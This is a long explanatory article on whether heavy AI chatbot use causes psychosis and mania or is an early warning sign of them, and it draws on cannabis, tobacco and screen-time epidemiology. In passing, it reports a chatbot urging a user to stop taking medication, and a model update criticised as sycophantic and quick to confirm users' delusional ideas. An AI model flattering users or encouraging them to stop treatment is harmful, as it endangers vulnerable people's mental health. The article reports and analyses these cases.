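# Heavy chatbot use as a warning sign of mental illness rather than its cause

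## The question and the terms it needs

Some people who become psychotic (losing touch with reality) or manic (having abnormally high mood and energy) have spent long hours with AI chatbots in the weeks or months before. In 2025, psychiatrists began to ask in earnest whether the chatbots had anything to do with the illness. Heavy use might cause an illness or make one worse. It might also be an early change in behaviour caused by a developing illness, in which case it is a warning sign and taking the chatbot away would not cure the person.

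Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident and computational health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. Sarma explained in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that the showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause. No one would treat the mania by limiting the showers, but a relative who knew the habit might call the clinic sooner.

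Sarma thinks chatbot use may work like the showers. López González reports three possibilities in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy use could be a symptom, with a person sliding into psychosis chatting more, and about their delusions. It could be a precipitant, which sets off psychosis in someone with no predisposition to it, as lack of sleep or certain drugs can. Or it could aggravate an illness that was coming anyway, making it start sooner or become more severe. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger an episode in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but does not rule it out.

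Another possibility is a shared cause, something that produces both the heavy use and the illness. In *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in a British psychiatric journal, Kumari and Otermans (2026) suggest loneliness, low self-esteem and stress as candidates, since each could make a person more likely to lean on a chatbot and to develop delusions. Their wording also allows for a chain in which loneliness leads to heavy use and the use then leads to delusions, which would make the chatbot a cause.

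Sleep loss is ambiguous in the same way. Someone who cannot sleep may fill the night by talking to a chatbot, so sleeplessness could cause both the chatting and the manic episode that follows. In the editorial *Chatbots and delusions*, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposes the opposite order, in which the chatbot keeps the conversation going through the night and the lost sleep contributes to the mania. Both accounts involve little sleep and heavy chatting followed by mania. They differ only in whether the sleeplessness or the chatting began first, which patients and families often cannot reconstruct.

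Different explanations can hold for different patients. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* sorts patients into groups because chatbots had figured in their illnesses in different ways. The explanations can also follow one another in a single person. Suppose a student sleeps badly after a bereavement and starts talking to a chatbot at night. As mania sets in, the student talks to it more, because manic people talk more. The chatbot agrees with everything, the plans grow wilder, and the student stops going to bed. Within a month, the chatbot use and the illness have shared a cause, the use has been a symptom, and it has made the illness worse. A doctor who first meets the student at the end of that month sees only the combined result. *You're Not Crazy*, by UCSF psychiatrists, describes a somewhat similar mix in a patient whose psychosis came back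 after she had stopped antipsychotic medication, restarted prescription stimulants and carried on with immersive chatbot use.

### Psychosis, mania and the time before

Psychosis is a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that several different illnesses can produce, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder among them. Its core is a distortion of reality serious enough to matter clinically, and it shows itself mainly in delusions and hallucinations, often with disorganised thinking. A delusion is a fixed false belief that resists evidence: that the neighbours are agents, say, or that one has discovered the equation behind the universe. A hallucination is a sensory experience with nothing outside to produce it, such as a voice in an empty room. (Engineers use "hallucination" for a false statement in a chatbot's output, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

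Mania, the high phase of bipolar disorder, is a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, with little need for sleep. Østergaard lists elation, racing thoughts, talkativeness and hypersexuality among its symptoms. Severe mania can include delusions, usually grandiose ones. Østergaard thinks some of the cases that journalists described as psychosis may well have been psychotic mania.

Neither condition usually starts suddenly. Before a first psychotic episode, many people go through a prodrome, a period of milder changes that lasts weeks to years. They may withdraw from friends, do worse at school or work, grow suspicious, or develop odd preoccupations. Clinicians can identify a prodrome with certainty only afterwards, because many people show the same changes and never become psychotic. To study the period as it happens, researchers recruit people who meet criteria for "clinical high risk"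 in a structured interview. First-episode psychosis is the point at which a person first meets the criteria for a psychotic disorder, and most researchers measure "before" and "after" from that date.

The length and timing of the prodrome make it hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use is a cause of mental illness or an early sign of it. *Preventing Mental, Emotional, and Behavioral Disorders Among Young People* (O'Connell, Boat and Warner, 2009) reports that, across mental disorders in general, the first symptoms appear about two to four years before the full illness. A person may therefore start using chatbots heavily well after the illness began but well before it is diagnosed. The prodrome of schizophrenia and related disorders also falls in adolescence and early adulthood, which *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes are the ages at which people use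 generative AI most. Many young people who are about to become psychotic will therefore use chatbots often only because their classmates do too.

### Where the term "AI psychosis" came from

The worry predates the label. In August 2023 Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* which asked whether chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Østergaard later wrote that the editorial was based on speculation. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) recounts its reasoning that a chatbot seems alive although its user knows it is a machine, that this tension could unsettle a predisposed person, and that a chatbot which readily confirms far-fetched ideas would make matters worse. There were no verified cases, so the editorial offered imagined ones, such as a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying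 through the chatbot.

Then letters began to arrive, mostly from relatives. In the spring and summer of 2025, newspapers and magazines ran many similar stories. The *New York Times* described an accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it whether the world was a simulation. ChatGPT encouraged the accountant to stop taking medication. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Around the same time, GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, received an update that critics found too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. By September, "AI psychosis" was common enough that a member of the American Dialect Society logged it as a new term in a post to the society's mailing list titled *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

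Clinicians have objected to the term "AI psychosis" on two grounds. James MacCabe, who studies psychosis at King's College London, would prefer "AI delusional disorder", because the reports describe delusions and seldom the other symptoms of psychosis. Sarma objects to putting "AI" in front of the illness, because that implies AI caused it. Sarma and the UCSF psychiatrist Joseph Pierre therefore use "AI-associated psychosis", and *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-associated delusions". No diagnostic manual contains any of these terms. "AI-associated psychosis" means psychosis that appears or worsens alongside chatbot use, whichever led to the other.

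The label probably also groups different things together. In *What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, says that what clinicians see in emergency departments "seems very different" from what the popular press worries about. Torous and two co-authors have proposed dividing cases by the role the AI plays in a patient's delusions.

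Experts disagree less than they seem to about whether chatbots can cause mental illness. Østergaard told Aarhus University for *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that he was "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but added that a personal opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. The subtitle of Sarma's interview answers "Probably not" to the question whether AI can cause psychosis. But Østergaard is talking about people already prone to mental illness, and Sarma grants that a chatbot might bring forward or deepen an episode in those people. Montag and Becker (2026) argue in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* that no single factor explains why anyone develops a mental disorder, since genes, personality, stress and social support all affect one another and the use of technology. That is surely right, but it does not settle whether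 chatbots are one of the factors, or how large a one.

### Correlates, markers and causes

Psychiatry had trouble with this sort of question long before chatbots existed. Kraemer, Kazdin and Offord (1997) complained that researchers used "risk factor" and "cause" so loosely that they misled one another and policymakers. They proposed a series of definitions, each requiring more proof than the last.

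A correlate is anything associated with the outcome, whether it comes before or after. A cough is a correlate of influenza, but influenza causes the cough, and a cough suppressant does not prevent infection. A risk factor is a correlate that researchers have shown to come before the outcome. If they have also shown that changing it changes the outcome, it is a causal risk factor, as smoking is for lung cancer. If they have not, it is only a marker. Some markers, like a person's genes, are fixed, while others vary. *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"* (Schooling and Jones, 2018) gives the example of smokers' yellow fingers. They appear years before the tumour and predict it quite well, but scrubbing them clean would not reduce the risk.

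In a later paper, *How Do Risk Factors Work Together?*, Kraemer's group introduced the term "proxy risk factor" for a factor that predicts an illness only because it is correlated with a stronger one. Yellow fingers are a proxy for smoking, because once a doctor knows how much a patient smokes, the colour of the fingers adds almost no information about the patient's risk. If sleeplessness or loneliness causes both heavy chatbot use and psychosis, the chatbot use is a proxy too. Researchers can test this by also measuring loneliness and sleep and checking whether chatbot use still predicts psychosis.

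An early symptom is harder to tell apart from a risk factor. Suppose a study follows healthy-looking people for two years and finds that those who used chatbots most were most likely to have a first psychotic episode. The heavy use came first, so it passes the test for a risk factor. But the prodrome may already have begun and led to the heavy use, which epidemiologists call reverse causation. Because the start of an illness often can't be dated, heavy use that came before the diagnosis did not necessarily come before the illness.

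Whether an aggravator counts as a cause depends on the outcome being considered. If a chatbot brings an episode forward by six months in a person who would have had it anyway, it is a cause of the episode's timing but not of the person ever becoming psychotic. The timing matters because six more months of health at age nineteen can determine whether someone finishes school. Studies that count only who eventually falls ill will miss this effect.

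Kraemer and colleagues also based their definitions on what researchers have documented, not on what they suspect. "Marker" therefore covers both a factor that people have changed without affecting the outcome and a factor that nobody has yet tried to change. If heavy chatbot use is called a marker only because nobody has tried to change it, the label reflects a gap in the evidence. A company that cited the label as proof that chatbots do not cause mental illness would be misusing the word.

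### What makes a warning sign accurate

A warning sign can be real and still be of little use for picking out individuals. Its usefulness depends on four numbers. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who show the sign, and specificity is the share of well people who don't. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people assessed. Positive predictive value is the share of people with the sign who have the condition or will develop it, which is the number that matters to someone who has just been warned.

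If 10 of 1,000 people will become psychotic, a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 who will stay well. Only 8 of the 107 people flagged will become psychotic, so the test's positive predictive value is about 7%. If 200 of the 1,000 will become psychotic, the same test flags 160 of them and 80 of the others, and its positive predictive value rises to about 67% because the base rate is higher.

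Even where a higher base rate makes prediction easier, most high-risk labels can be wrong. Østergaard's own group trained an algorithm on the health records of 24,449 Danish patients, using more than a thousand variables for each, to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Dolan reports that of every 100 patients it labelled high-risk, about 13 were later diagnosed with one of the two disorders.

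None of these numbers depends on why the sign and the illness go together. A proxy or an early symptom can predict an illness very well without causing it, and a cause can predict it badly if nearly everyone is exposed to that cause. If every nineteen-year-old talked to a chatbot for three hours a day, hours of use could not distinguish the vulnerable ones from the rest, however much harm that use did.

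### Why the answer matters

Schooling and Jones say that a good predictor shows whom to help, while a cause shows what to change. If chatbots bring on or worsen psychosis, a company can make its chatbot less flattering, or have it end conversations that have run all night, for all its users at once and without knowing who is vulnerable. If heavy use is only a marker, these changes will prevent few or no episodes, and someone needs to notice the person and get them to a doctor.

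Mistaking a warning sign for a cause, or a cause for a warning sign, does harm. Cardiologists long assumed that high-density lipoprotein, the "good" cholesterol, protected the heart, because people with more of it had less heart disease. Low levels turned out to predict heart disease without causing it, and Schooling and Jones count an entire class of failed drugs among the consequences of the mistake. The opposite mistake would be to assume that heavy chatbot users who fall ill would have done so anyway, and to leave alone a product that was making them worse.

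Markers are also more likely than causes to lose their predictive value as circumstances change. Smoking damages lungs in any country and any decade, but yellow fingers would stop predicting cancer if all smokers used filter holders. If heavy chatbot use is a marker at all, it is the kind that loses its value, because what counts as heavy changes each year as the technology spreads.

Sarma hopes that chat logs will yield markers of an acute crisis, and has suggested that companies might use them to restrict the user's access to the chatbot or, when the user is a child, to alert the parents. Restricting access helps if the chatting feeds the illness. If the chatting is only a sign of illness, like the showers, restricting access removes the sign but doesn't treat the illness. Alerting a parent could do some good under any of the four explanations, as long as the alerts are right often enough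 for parents to heed them and treatment is available.

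## How researchers tell a marker from a cause: cannabis, tobacco and screen time

Psychiatrists have argued since the 1980s about whether cannabis causes psychosis, and have since had similar arguments about tobacco and screens. Each time, they had to explain why people who fell ill had so often been heavy users beforehand. *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, a 2006 review, lists three possible explanations: cannabis triggers schizophrenia in vulnerable people, people with schizophrenia use cannabis to relieve their symptoms, or something else raises the risk of both. The possible explanations for chatbots are nearly the same, so the methods used in these disputes are worth applying where they fit.

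### What each explanation predicts

| If heavy use is... | Timing | Dose | Stopping | Siblings who differ in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an early symptom | Use climbs after the first subtle changes; use from many years before the diagnosis predicts little | Sicker people use more | The illness carries on | The heavier user is ill more often, because the illness had already begun |
| a cause in people who would have stayed well | Use starts before any change; use from many years earlier still predicts illness | Risk rises with hours or intensity | Fewer people fall ill, if they stop early enough | The heavier user falls ill more often |
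| an aggravator | Vulnerability or symptoms come first; heavy users fall ill younger or more severely | Risk rises with use, mostly in vulnerable people | Symptoms ease, or relapses become rarer | Both may fall ill, the heavier user sooner or worse |
| a product of a shared cause | The third factor comes before both | Use and risk rise together with the third factor | Nothing changes unless the third factor does | The difference in risk shrinks if the factor lies in the genes or the home |

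Comparing light and heavy users is the least useful way to tell the four explanations apart, because under all of them the heaviest users are the most likely to be ill. Seeing what happens when people stop is the most useful, but people rarely stop for reasons unrelated to their health, and doctors rarely change only one thing at a time.

Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history who began talking to a chatbot about her unhappy marriage. Over about a year, her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night, and she came to believe her husband was secretly writing the replies. Her doctors prescribed antipsychotic medication, restored her sleep, reduced her chatbot use and arranged psychotherapy. Her symptoms faded over the following weeks, but nobody can tell how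 much the reduced chatbot use contributed. Treuer and Incze accept that emerging psychosis or loneliness may lead people to chatbots in the first place.

### Why "the use came first" proves little

Epidemiologists weigh many kinds of evidence when they judge causation, but the only one they regard as essential is that the exposure came before the disease. This is hard to establish for schizophrenia because early symptoms, known as the prodrome, appear before diagnosis. A teenager who takes up cannabis because of early anxiety or low mood will still appear in the records as a cannabis user first and a patient later.

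One remedy is to exclude people who already had symptoms. The review *Adverse effects of heavy cannabis use* describes a birth cohort in Dunedin, New Zealand, in which teenagers who used cannabis at 15 had 4.5 times the odds of a schizophrenia-like psychosis at 26. When researchers excluded those who had reported psychotic symptoms at 11, the figure fell to 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.73 to 13.29. That range includes both no effect and a very large one. In another New Zealand cohort, in Christchurch, young people with psychotic symptoms went on to use less cannabis, the opposite of what self-medication would produce.

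Another remedy is to count only use from long before the diagnosis. Researchers in Sweden linked national hospital, outpatient and crime registers and found that people with a record of cannabis abuse had 10.4 times the odds of a later schizophrenia diagnosis. (For a rare illness, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks.) When they required at least seven years between the abuse record and the diagnosis, the odds ratio fell to 4.2. Much of the original association therefore came from years in which the illness may already have been under way. Reverse causation need not explain the whole drop, though. If cannabis does contribute to schizophrenia, its effect could also fade after people quit.

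A seven-year gap is not yet possible for chatbots, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and no one will have used it for seven years until late 2029. Someone who had a first psychotic episode in 2025 after a three-year prodrome was already changing when ChatGPT was released. For now, researchers can exclude people with early symptoms only if someone recorded those symptoms at the time, as the Dunedin team did.

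### A shared cause in numbers

An invented example shows how large an association a shared cause can produce. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone, and that 5% of a population of one million are vulnerable to psychosis, perhaps through chronic sleeplessness. Heavy chatbot users make up 30% of the vulnerable people and 10% of everyone else. Each year, 1% of the vulnerable people and 0.02% of everyone else have a first psychotic episode. Heavy users would then have first episodes at about 2.6 times the rate of other people.

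| | People | New cases a year | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, vulnerable | 15,000 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Heavy users, not vulnerable | 95,000 | 19 | 20 |
| **All heavy users** | **110,000** | **169** | **154** |
| Other people, vulnerable | 35,000 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Other people, not vulnerable | 855,000 | 171 | 20 |
| **All other people** | **890,000** | **521** | **59** |

Heavy users fall ill 2.6 times as often as everyone else, even though their use does not affect their risk. This is because about 14% of heavy users are vulnerable, compared with about 4% of other people. Among vulnerable people, heavy users have the same risk as the rest, and the same is true among people who are not vulnerable.

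A dose-response pattern can appear in the same way. Suppose 10% of vulnerable people and 1% of the rest use chatbots for more than five hours a day. These 14,500 people would have about 52 new cases a year, or 358 per 100,000. Annual risk would then rise from 59 to 154 to 358 per 100,000 as use increased, which a reader could easily mistake for strong evidence of harm.

A researcher who knew exactly who was vulnerable could remove the illusion of causation by comparing people who were equally vulnerable, but real measures are less precise. If a questionnaire identified only 60% of the vulnerable people, the other 40% would remain mixed in with everyone else, and heavy users in that mixed group would still fall ill at a rate of about 78 per 100,000, compared with 36 among the rest of that group. Adjusting for a poorly measured factor therefore removes only part of the bias, and the remaining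 association can seem to have withstood a proper test.

### Cases that would occur by chance

Even without any shared cause, some people will become psychotic while using a chatbot, because chatbots have so many users. The expected number each year is the yearly rate of first-episode psychosis multiplied by the number of users. *The contribution of cannabis use to variation in the incidence of psychotic disorder* (Di Forti, Quattrone and colleagues, 2019) reports adjusted rates among adults aged 18 to 64 of 21.0 per 100,000 people a year in Bologna, 45.7 in London and 46.1 in the Paris suburb of Val-de-Marne, based on people who came to psychiatric services between 2010 and 2015.

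At those rates, 21,000 to 46,100 of every 100 million weekly users would have a first psychotic episode in a given year, or roughly 400 to 890 a week. A service with 500 million weekly users would have 105,000 to 230,500 such cases a year. If 11% of users were heavy users, as in the invented example, 2,300 to 5,100 of the cases per 100 million would be among them. European rates from a decade ago may be wrong for users elsewhere, but even if they were off by a factor of two, there would still be thousands of cases.

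Dozens of press reports or hundreds of letters from relatives are therefore compatible with chatbots doing no harm or doing harm on a large scale. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth among all users, they would add 2,100 to 4,600 cases a year per 100 million. That is a lot of people, but it is much smaller than the difference between Bologna and London. A count of cases can't show whether chatbots cause harm unless someone compares the rate among users with the rate among similar people who use chatbots less.

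### Cannabis: dose and potency

Cannabis researchers have made that comparison many times. In the most famous cohort, 50,465 Swedish conscripts reported at about age 18 how often they had used cannabis, and researchers followed their hospital records. After both 15 and 27 years, those who had used it more often were more likely to have developed schizophrenia. According to *The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use*, regular users in smaller cohorts in the Netherlands, Germany and New Zealand had two to three times the risk of non-users.

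Di Forti and colleagues asked 901 patients with first-episode psychosis and 1,237 other residents, at ten sites in Europe and one in Brazil, about their lifetime cannabis use. After adjustment for age, gender and ethnicity, daily users had 6.2 times the odds of psychosis that non-users had. The ratio fell to 3.2 when the researchers also adjusted for education, employment, tobacco and other drugs, and some unmeasured difference may account for part of what remains. But the adjustment could also have gone too far, since people often leave school or lose jobs in the early phase before a first episode, when being out of work can be part of the illness.

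Potency provides a kind of evidence that hours of use can't. Di Forti and colleagues classed cannabis as high-potency if it typically contained at least 10% THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. Compared with non-users, daily users of weaker cannabis had 2.2 times the odds of psychosis, and daily users of high-potency cannabis had 4.8 times the odds. Psychosis was also more common in places where more of the general population used cannabis daily (correlation 0.8). Assuming the link is causal, the researchers estimated that removing high-potency cannabis would prevent 12% of first episodes of psychosis across all the sites and 50% in Amsterdam.

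This reasoning assumes that patients remember and report their cannabis use as accurately as healthy people do. To avoid prompting anyone, the researchers didn't mention cannabis in their recruitment materials. The reasoning also assumes that people heading for psychosis don't seek out stronger cannabis, and that assumption is harder to check. By 2026, the review *Mental health consequences of contemporary cannabis use in Europe* counted the link between cannabis and psychosis among the best documented in psychiatric epidemiology, but finding an association repeatedly doesn't show what causes it.

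Researchers could make a similar comparison for chatbots, and in one respect more easily, because the services keep dated records and patients would not have to remember their use. The closest equivalent to cannabis potency may be sycophancy. A company can make its chatbot more flattering for all its users on a single day, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025, so vulnerable people would not have chosen the stronger version themselves, as they might with cannabis. Researchers could compare new cases among users before and after such a change with new cases among non-users over the same months. The change would have to last long enough for illnesses to appear, and researchers would have to rule out a rise in diagnoses caused only by news coverage alerting doctors.

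Volunteers given THC in laboratory experiments have had brief psychotic experiences, so cannabis has a known route to something like the illness, whereas any effect of a chatbot would have to work through beliefs, sleep, isolation and emotion. Such an effect is possible, but it is hard to infer from what cannabis does.

### Relatives who differ in their use

Genes and upbringing are the most obvious shared causes, and researchers can hold much of both constant by comparing members of the same family. Full siblings share about half their genes and usually grow up in the same home. If one sibling abused cannabis and the other did not, a difference in their risk of schizophrenia cannot come from anything they share.

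The Swedish researchers used national registers to identify 5,456 people under 50 who were first diagnosed with schizophrenia between 2000 and 2010, and matched each to five people without the diagnosis. About 10.3% of the patients had an earlier record of cannabis abuse, compared with 1.2% of the others. The researchers then compared pairs of cousins, half-siblings and full siblings in which one had abused cannabis and the other had not.

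| Odds ratio for schizophrenia after cannabis abuse | Any time before diagnosis | At least 7 years before |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| Full siblings who differed in use | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Identical twins who differed in use (estimated) | 3.9 | 1.7 |

The odds ratio fell as the relatives became closer, as it would if shared genes contributed to both cannabis abuse and schizophrenia. Accounting for family background and the seven-year gap reduced a tenfold difference to a twofold one. From the remaining association, the researchers concluded that cannabis abuse is one direct cause of schizophrenia, although the raw association greatly overstates its effect. The figures for identical twins are less reliable than the others because Sweden had fewer than five suitable pairs, so the researchers extrapolated from the trend in other relatives.

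They ran the same comparison for other drugs, and the results are the best argument for the method. In the general population, abuse of opiates and sedatives predicted schizophrenia about as strongly as cannabis did. Those figures alone would make both drugs look like causes, although there is little other evidence that either causes psychosis. The associations shrank sharply among relatives and disappeared in the estimated twins.

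A sibling comparison assumes that whatever makes one sibling a heavy user does not separately make that sibling ill. That assumption can fail, because bullying, a head injury or a bad year at university can affect only one sibling. The method also does not deal with reverse causation, since a sibling who already has early symptoms may use more because of them, so the researchers needed the seven-year gap as well. Errors in the records also tend to weaken a real association more among siblings than in the general population.

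A sibling comparison of chatbot use would need records of use and diagnoses for many thousands of sibling pairs. Nordic health registers could supply the diagnoses, but the usage data belong to companies, and no country has a register of them. A smaller, cheaper study could recruit patients after a first episode, each with a brother or sister, and ask both for their chat histories. It could show whether the patient's use had been unusual for the family.

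### Genes as a natural lottery

Mendelian randomisation relies on people receiving their genes at random from their parents. Some genetic variants make people slightly more likely to try cannabis. If cannabis causes schizophrenia, carriers of those variants should develop it slightly more often. Illness cannot change the genes a person received at conception, so reverse causation cannot produce this result. Researchers can also run the test in the other direction, using variants linked to schizophrenia to see whether a liability to the illness leads people to use cannabis.

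Gage, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing causality in associations between cannabis use and schizophrenia risk*, tested for causation in both directions. Using 21 genetic variants linked to trying cannabis, they estimated that each doubling of the odds of trying it raised the odds of schizophrenia by 4%. Using 107 variants linked to schizophrenia, they estimated that each doubling of the odds of the illness raised the odds of trying cannabis by 10%, and the evidence for this was much stronger. As a check, they found that the cannabis variants did not predict height, which cannabis should not affect because most people start using it after they have nearly finished growing.

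A few weeks later Vaucher, Keating and colleagues (2017), in *Cannabis use and risk of schizophrenia*, reported that people who had used cannabis had 37% higher odds of schizophrenia than those who never had. They used ten genetic variants from the same survey of about 32,000 people. Most of the apparent disagreement with Gage and colleagues comes from the units. Before Vaucher's team converted its result into a comparison of users with non-users, it was about a 5% increase per doubling of the odds of use, almost exactly what Gage and colleagues had found. Gage and colleagues had converted their own result differently, estimating that someone with a 50% chance of trying cannabis had a risk at most 24% higher than someone with a 10% chance. Vaucher and colleagues did not test for an effect of schizophrenia on cannabis use, so their result can't show which effect is larger.

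The ten variants explained only 1% of the differences between people in whether they had used cannabis, so they were a weak test of whether cannabis leads to schizophrenia. The schizophrenia variants came from a much larger study, which may partly explain why the evidence that schizophrenia leads to cannabis use is stronger. *GWAS of lifetime cannabis use reveals new risk loci*, by Pasman, Verweij and colleagues, increased the number of people to 184,765 and again found that a liability to schizophrenia leads people to use cannabis. For the opposite direction, it found an odds ratio of 1.10 (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.21), according to *Factors Moderating the Association between Cannabis Use and Psychosis Risk*, so a small effect is likely but unproved.

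Newer studies have reached different results, largely because they measure a different exposure. The earlier teams all asked whether people had ever tried cannabis, which includes people who smoked it once. Johnson, Austin-Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-ancestry genetic investigation of schizophrenia, cannabis use disorder, and tobacco smoking*, looked at cannabis use disorder, in which people have lost control of their use, with data from 886,025 people of European ancestry. They found shared genetic causes and evidence that the disorder and schizophrenia each raise the risk of the other. Underwood and Hall (2026), in *Cannabis and Psychosis*, report that in the recent large studies the effect runs mainly from cannabis use disorder to schizophrenia, the reverse of the direction favoured ten years earlier.

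I would not treat this as settled.

Galimberti, Overstreet and colleagues (2025) found in *The genetic relationship between cannabis use disorder, cannabis use and psychiatric disorders* that cannabis use disorder appeared to be both a cause and an effect of most of the psychiatric disorders they tested, while plain cannabis use did not. Either the disorder damages mental health very broadly, or its genetic variants partly measure a general liability to mental illness. If the second is true, the method fails, because it assumes the variants affect the illness only through the drug.

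In *The impact of schizophrenia genetic load and heavy cannabis use*, Austin-Zimmerman, Spinazzola and colleagues (2024) gave each person a score for genetic risk of schizophrenia. The link between cannabis and psychosis held after they adjusted for this score. Among the European participants, the score did not predict who tried cannabis or how often they used it. That counts against shared genes as the main explanation for the link, although such scores capture only a fraction of the inherited risk.

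Researchers could not run the forward test for chatbots today. They would need a genetic survey of hundreds of thousands of people to find variants that predict heavy chatbot use, and those variants would probably also affect education, sleep or loneliness, which breaks the method's main assumption. The reverse test is much more feasible because the variants for schizophrenia are already known. Researchers would only have to ask the members of a large genetic database how much they use chatbots. If people with a high genetic risk of schizophrenia used them more, that would support the view that the liability leads to the use, but it would not rule out harm from the use.

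### Tobacco

People with schizophrenia smoke far more than others. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, about 72% of them smoked daily. Psychiatrists long assumed that patients smoked to relieve their symptoms, which would make smoking a consequence of the illness. Researchers later noticed that daily smokers had a higher risk of later psychosis and an earlier first episode.

In *Investigating causality in associations between smoking initiation and schizophrenia using Mendelian randomization*, Gage, Jones and colleagues (2017) used genetic variants to test whether smoking contributes to schizophrenia. They estimated that starting to smoke raised the odds of schizophrenia by 73%, but qualified the figure after loosening the statistical threshold to include more variants. When an estimate relies on only a few variants, one that affects the brain through a route other than smoking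 can produce most of it. Johnson and colleagues, with far more data, found evidence of causation in both directions, alongside shared genes. The genetic overlap between smoking and schizophrenia was about half as large as that between cannabis use disorder and schizophrenia.

Tobacco also complicates the cannabis research, because many people smoke the two together. Vaucher and colleagues therefore adjusted for smoking, and their estimate for cannabis changed little, from 1.37 to 1.41. Studies of chatbot use face the same problem. Someone who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning is also staying up late, and may be drinking coffee, taking stimulants or smoking cannabis. Researchers who record only the chatbot use may attribute the effects of these other things to it.

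The tobacco case is a warning to anyone persuaded by the comparison between heavy chatbot use and a manic patient's showers. Self-medication was a sensible explanation for smoking, and may still be partly right, but it discouraged people from looking for harm.

### Screens and adjustment for earlier problems

Screen time resembles chatbot use more closely than any drug does. Montag and Becker point out that radio, comic books, television and computer games each caused a panic in their day, but add that some worries proved valid, since the World Health Organization now recognises gaming disorder.

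*Trajectories of Adolescent Media Use and their Associations with Psychotic Experiences* (Paquin, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,226 people in Québec from infancy to age 23. They reported their weekly hours of television, video games, computer use and reading at 12, 13, 15 and 17. At 23 they answered 15 questions about psychotic experiences, such as hearing voices when alone. These experiences are far milder and more common than a psychotic disorder, and most people who have them never develop one.

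Those who had played video games most reported 3% to 7% more psychotic experiences than those who had played least. This is a small difference, since 5% is roughly one question answered "sometimes" instead of "never". Once the researchers adjusted for either mental health or relationships at age 12, the association was no longer statistically significant. Heavy gamers had already been more depressed, anxious and inattentive at that age, other children had bullied them more, and they had worse friendships. In this study, both the gaming and the psychotic experiences seem to result from these earlier troubles.

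Adjusting for earlier problems assumes that they caused the gaming, and not the other way round. If heavy gaming at 8 had made children anxious by 12, adjusting for anxiety would have hidden a real effect. Paquin and colleagues reduced this risk by accounting for media use at 8 when they looked at what predicted gaming. They could not adjust for what happened after 12, such as drug use or a family breakdown.

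Paquin and colleagues also identified a group whose computer use rose and then fell sharply by mid-adolescence, while most of their generation was spending more time online. This group reported 4% to 5% more psychotic experiences, and adjustment did not remove the difference. The median age at which participants first had such an experience was 15, so the researchers suggest that the experiences may have disrupted the computer use. A sudden drop from a person's usual chatbot use could therefore matter as much as a warning sign as heavy use. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in London concluded that simply getting adolescents off digital technology, without understanding why they use it, might be "at best, useless or even harmful".

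Mania has had less study. In *Screen time and manic symptoms in early adolescents* (2025), researchers followed 9,243 American children from the age of 10 or 11. Children with more screen time had slightly more manic symptoms two years later, and the link was stronger for social media and texting than for video games. The researchers attributed 9% of the association to shorter sleep, 48% to problematic social media use and 58% to problematic gaming, with the three overlapping. They treated these as steps between screen time and manic symptoms. But they defined "problematic" use by conflict, relapse and withdrawal, which a child at the start of a mood disorder might well show too. Studies of "problematic" chatbot use will have the same difficulty, since a scale that includes questions about distress and loss of control partly measures the illness it is supposed to predict.

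Paquin, Philippe and colleagues (2024) also compared people with themselves over time. *Associations between digital media use and psychotic experiences in young adults* surveyed 425 people aged 18 to 25 up to three times between May 2021 and January 2022. Someone's genes and childhood do not change between two surveys, so they cannot explain why that person had more psychotic experiences in one month than in another. As in other studies, the people who used digital media most had more psychotic experiences. But according to a report from the university on Newswise, spending more time on media did not seem to change how often a person had them over the six months. In a Taiwanese study that Paquin and colleagues cite, college students with more paranoid ideas were more likely to have developed an internet addiction a year later.

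This design suits chatbots well because it needs no genetic data or register, and phones can log the hours. It would miss harm that took years to build up, though, because it assumes that any effect appears between one survey and the next. It is also of little use for studying psychosis. At the highest of the European rates, 425 people followed for six months would have about 0.1 new cases, so researchers would have to repeat the study ten times to expect one. To see many new cases, they have to recruit people whose risk is already high.

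## Cohort studies of people at high risk of psychosis

Among 425 people at clinical high risk, researchers would expect about 38 first episodes of psychosis within six months, compared with 0.1 among 425 people in the general population. Most cohorts of high-risk people enrolled their members before ChatGPT existed, so they provide no direct evidence about chatbots. But they show how accurately clinicians can predict psychosis from early signs, and how much that accuracy depends on who is enrolled.

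### From hindsight to advance warning

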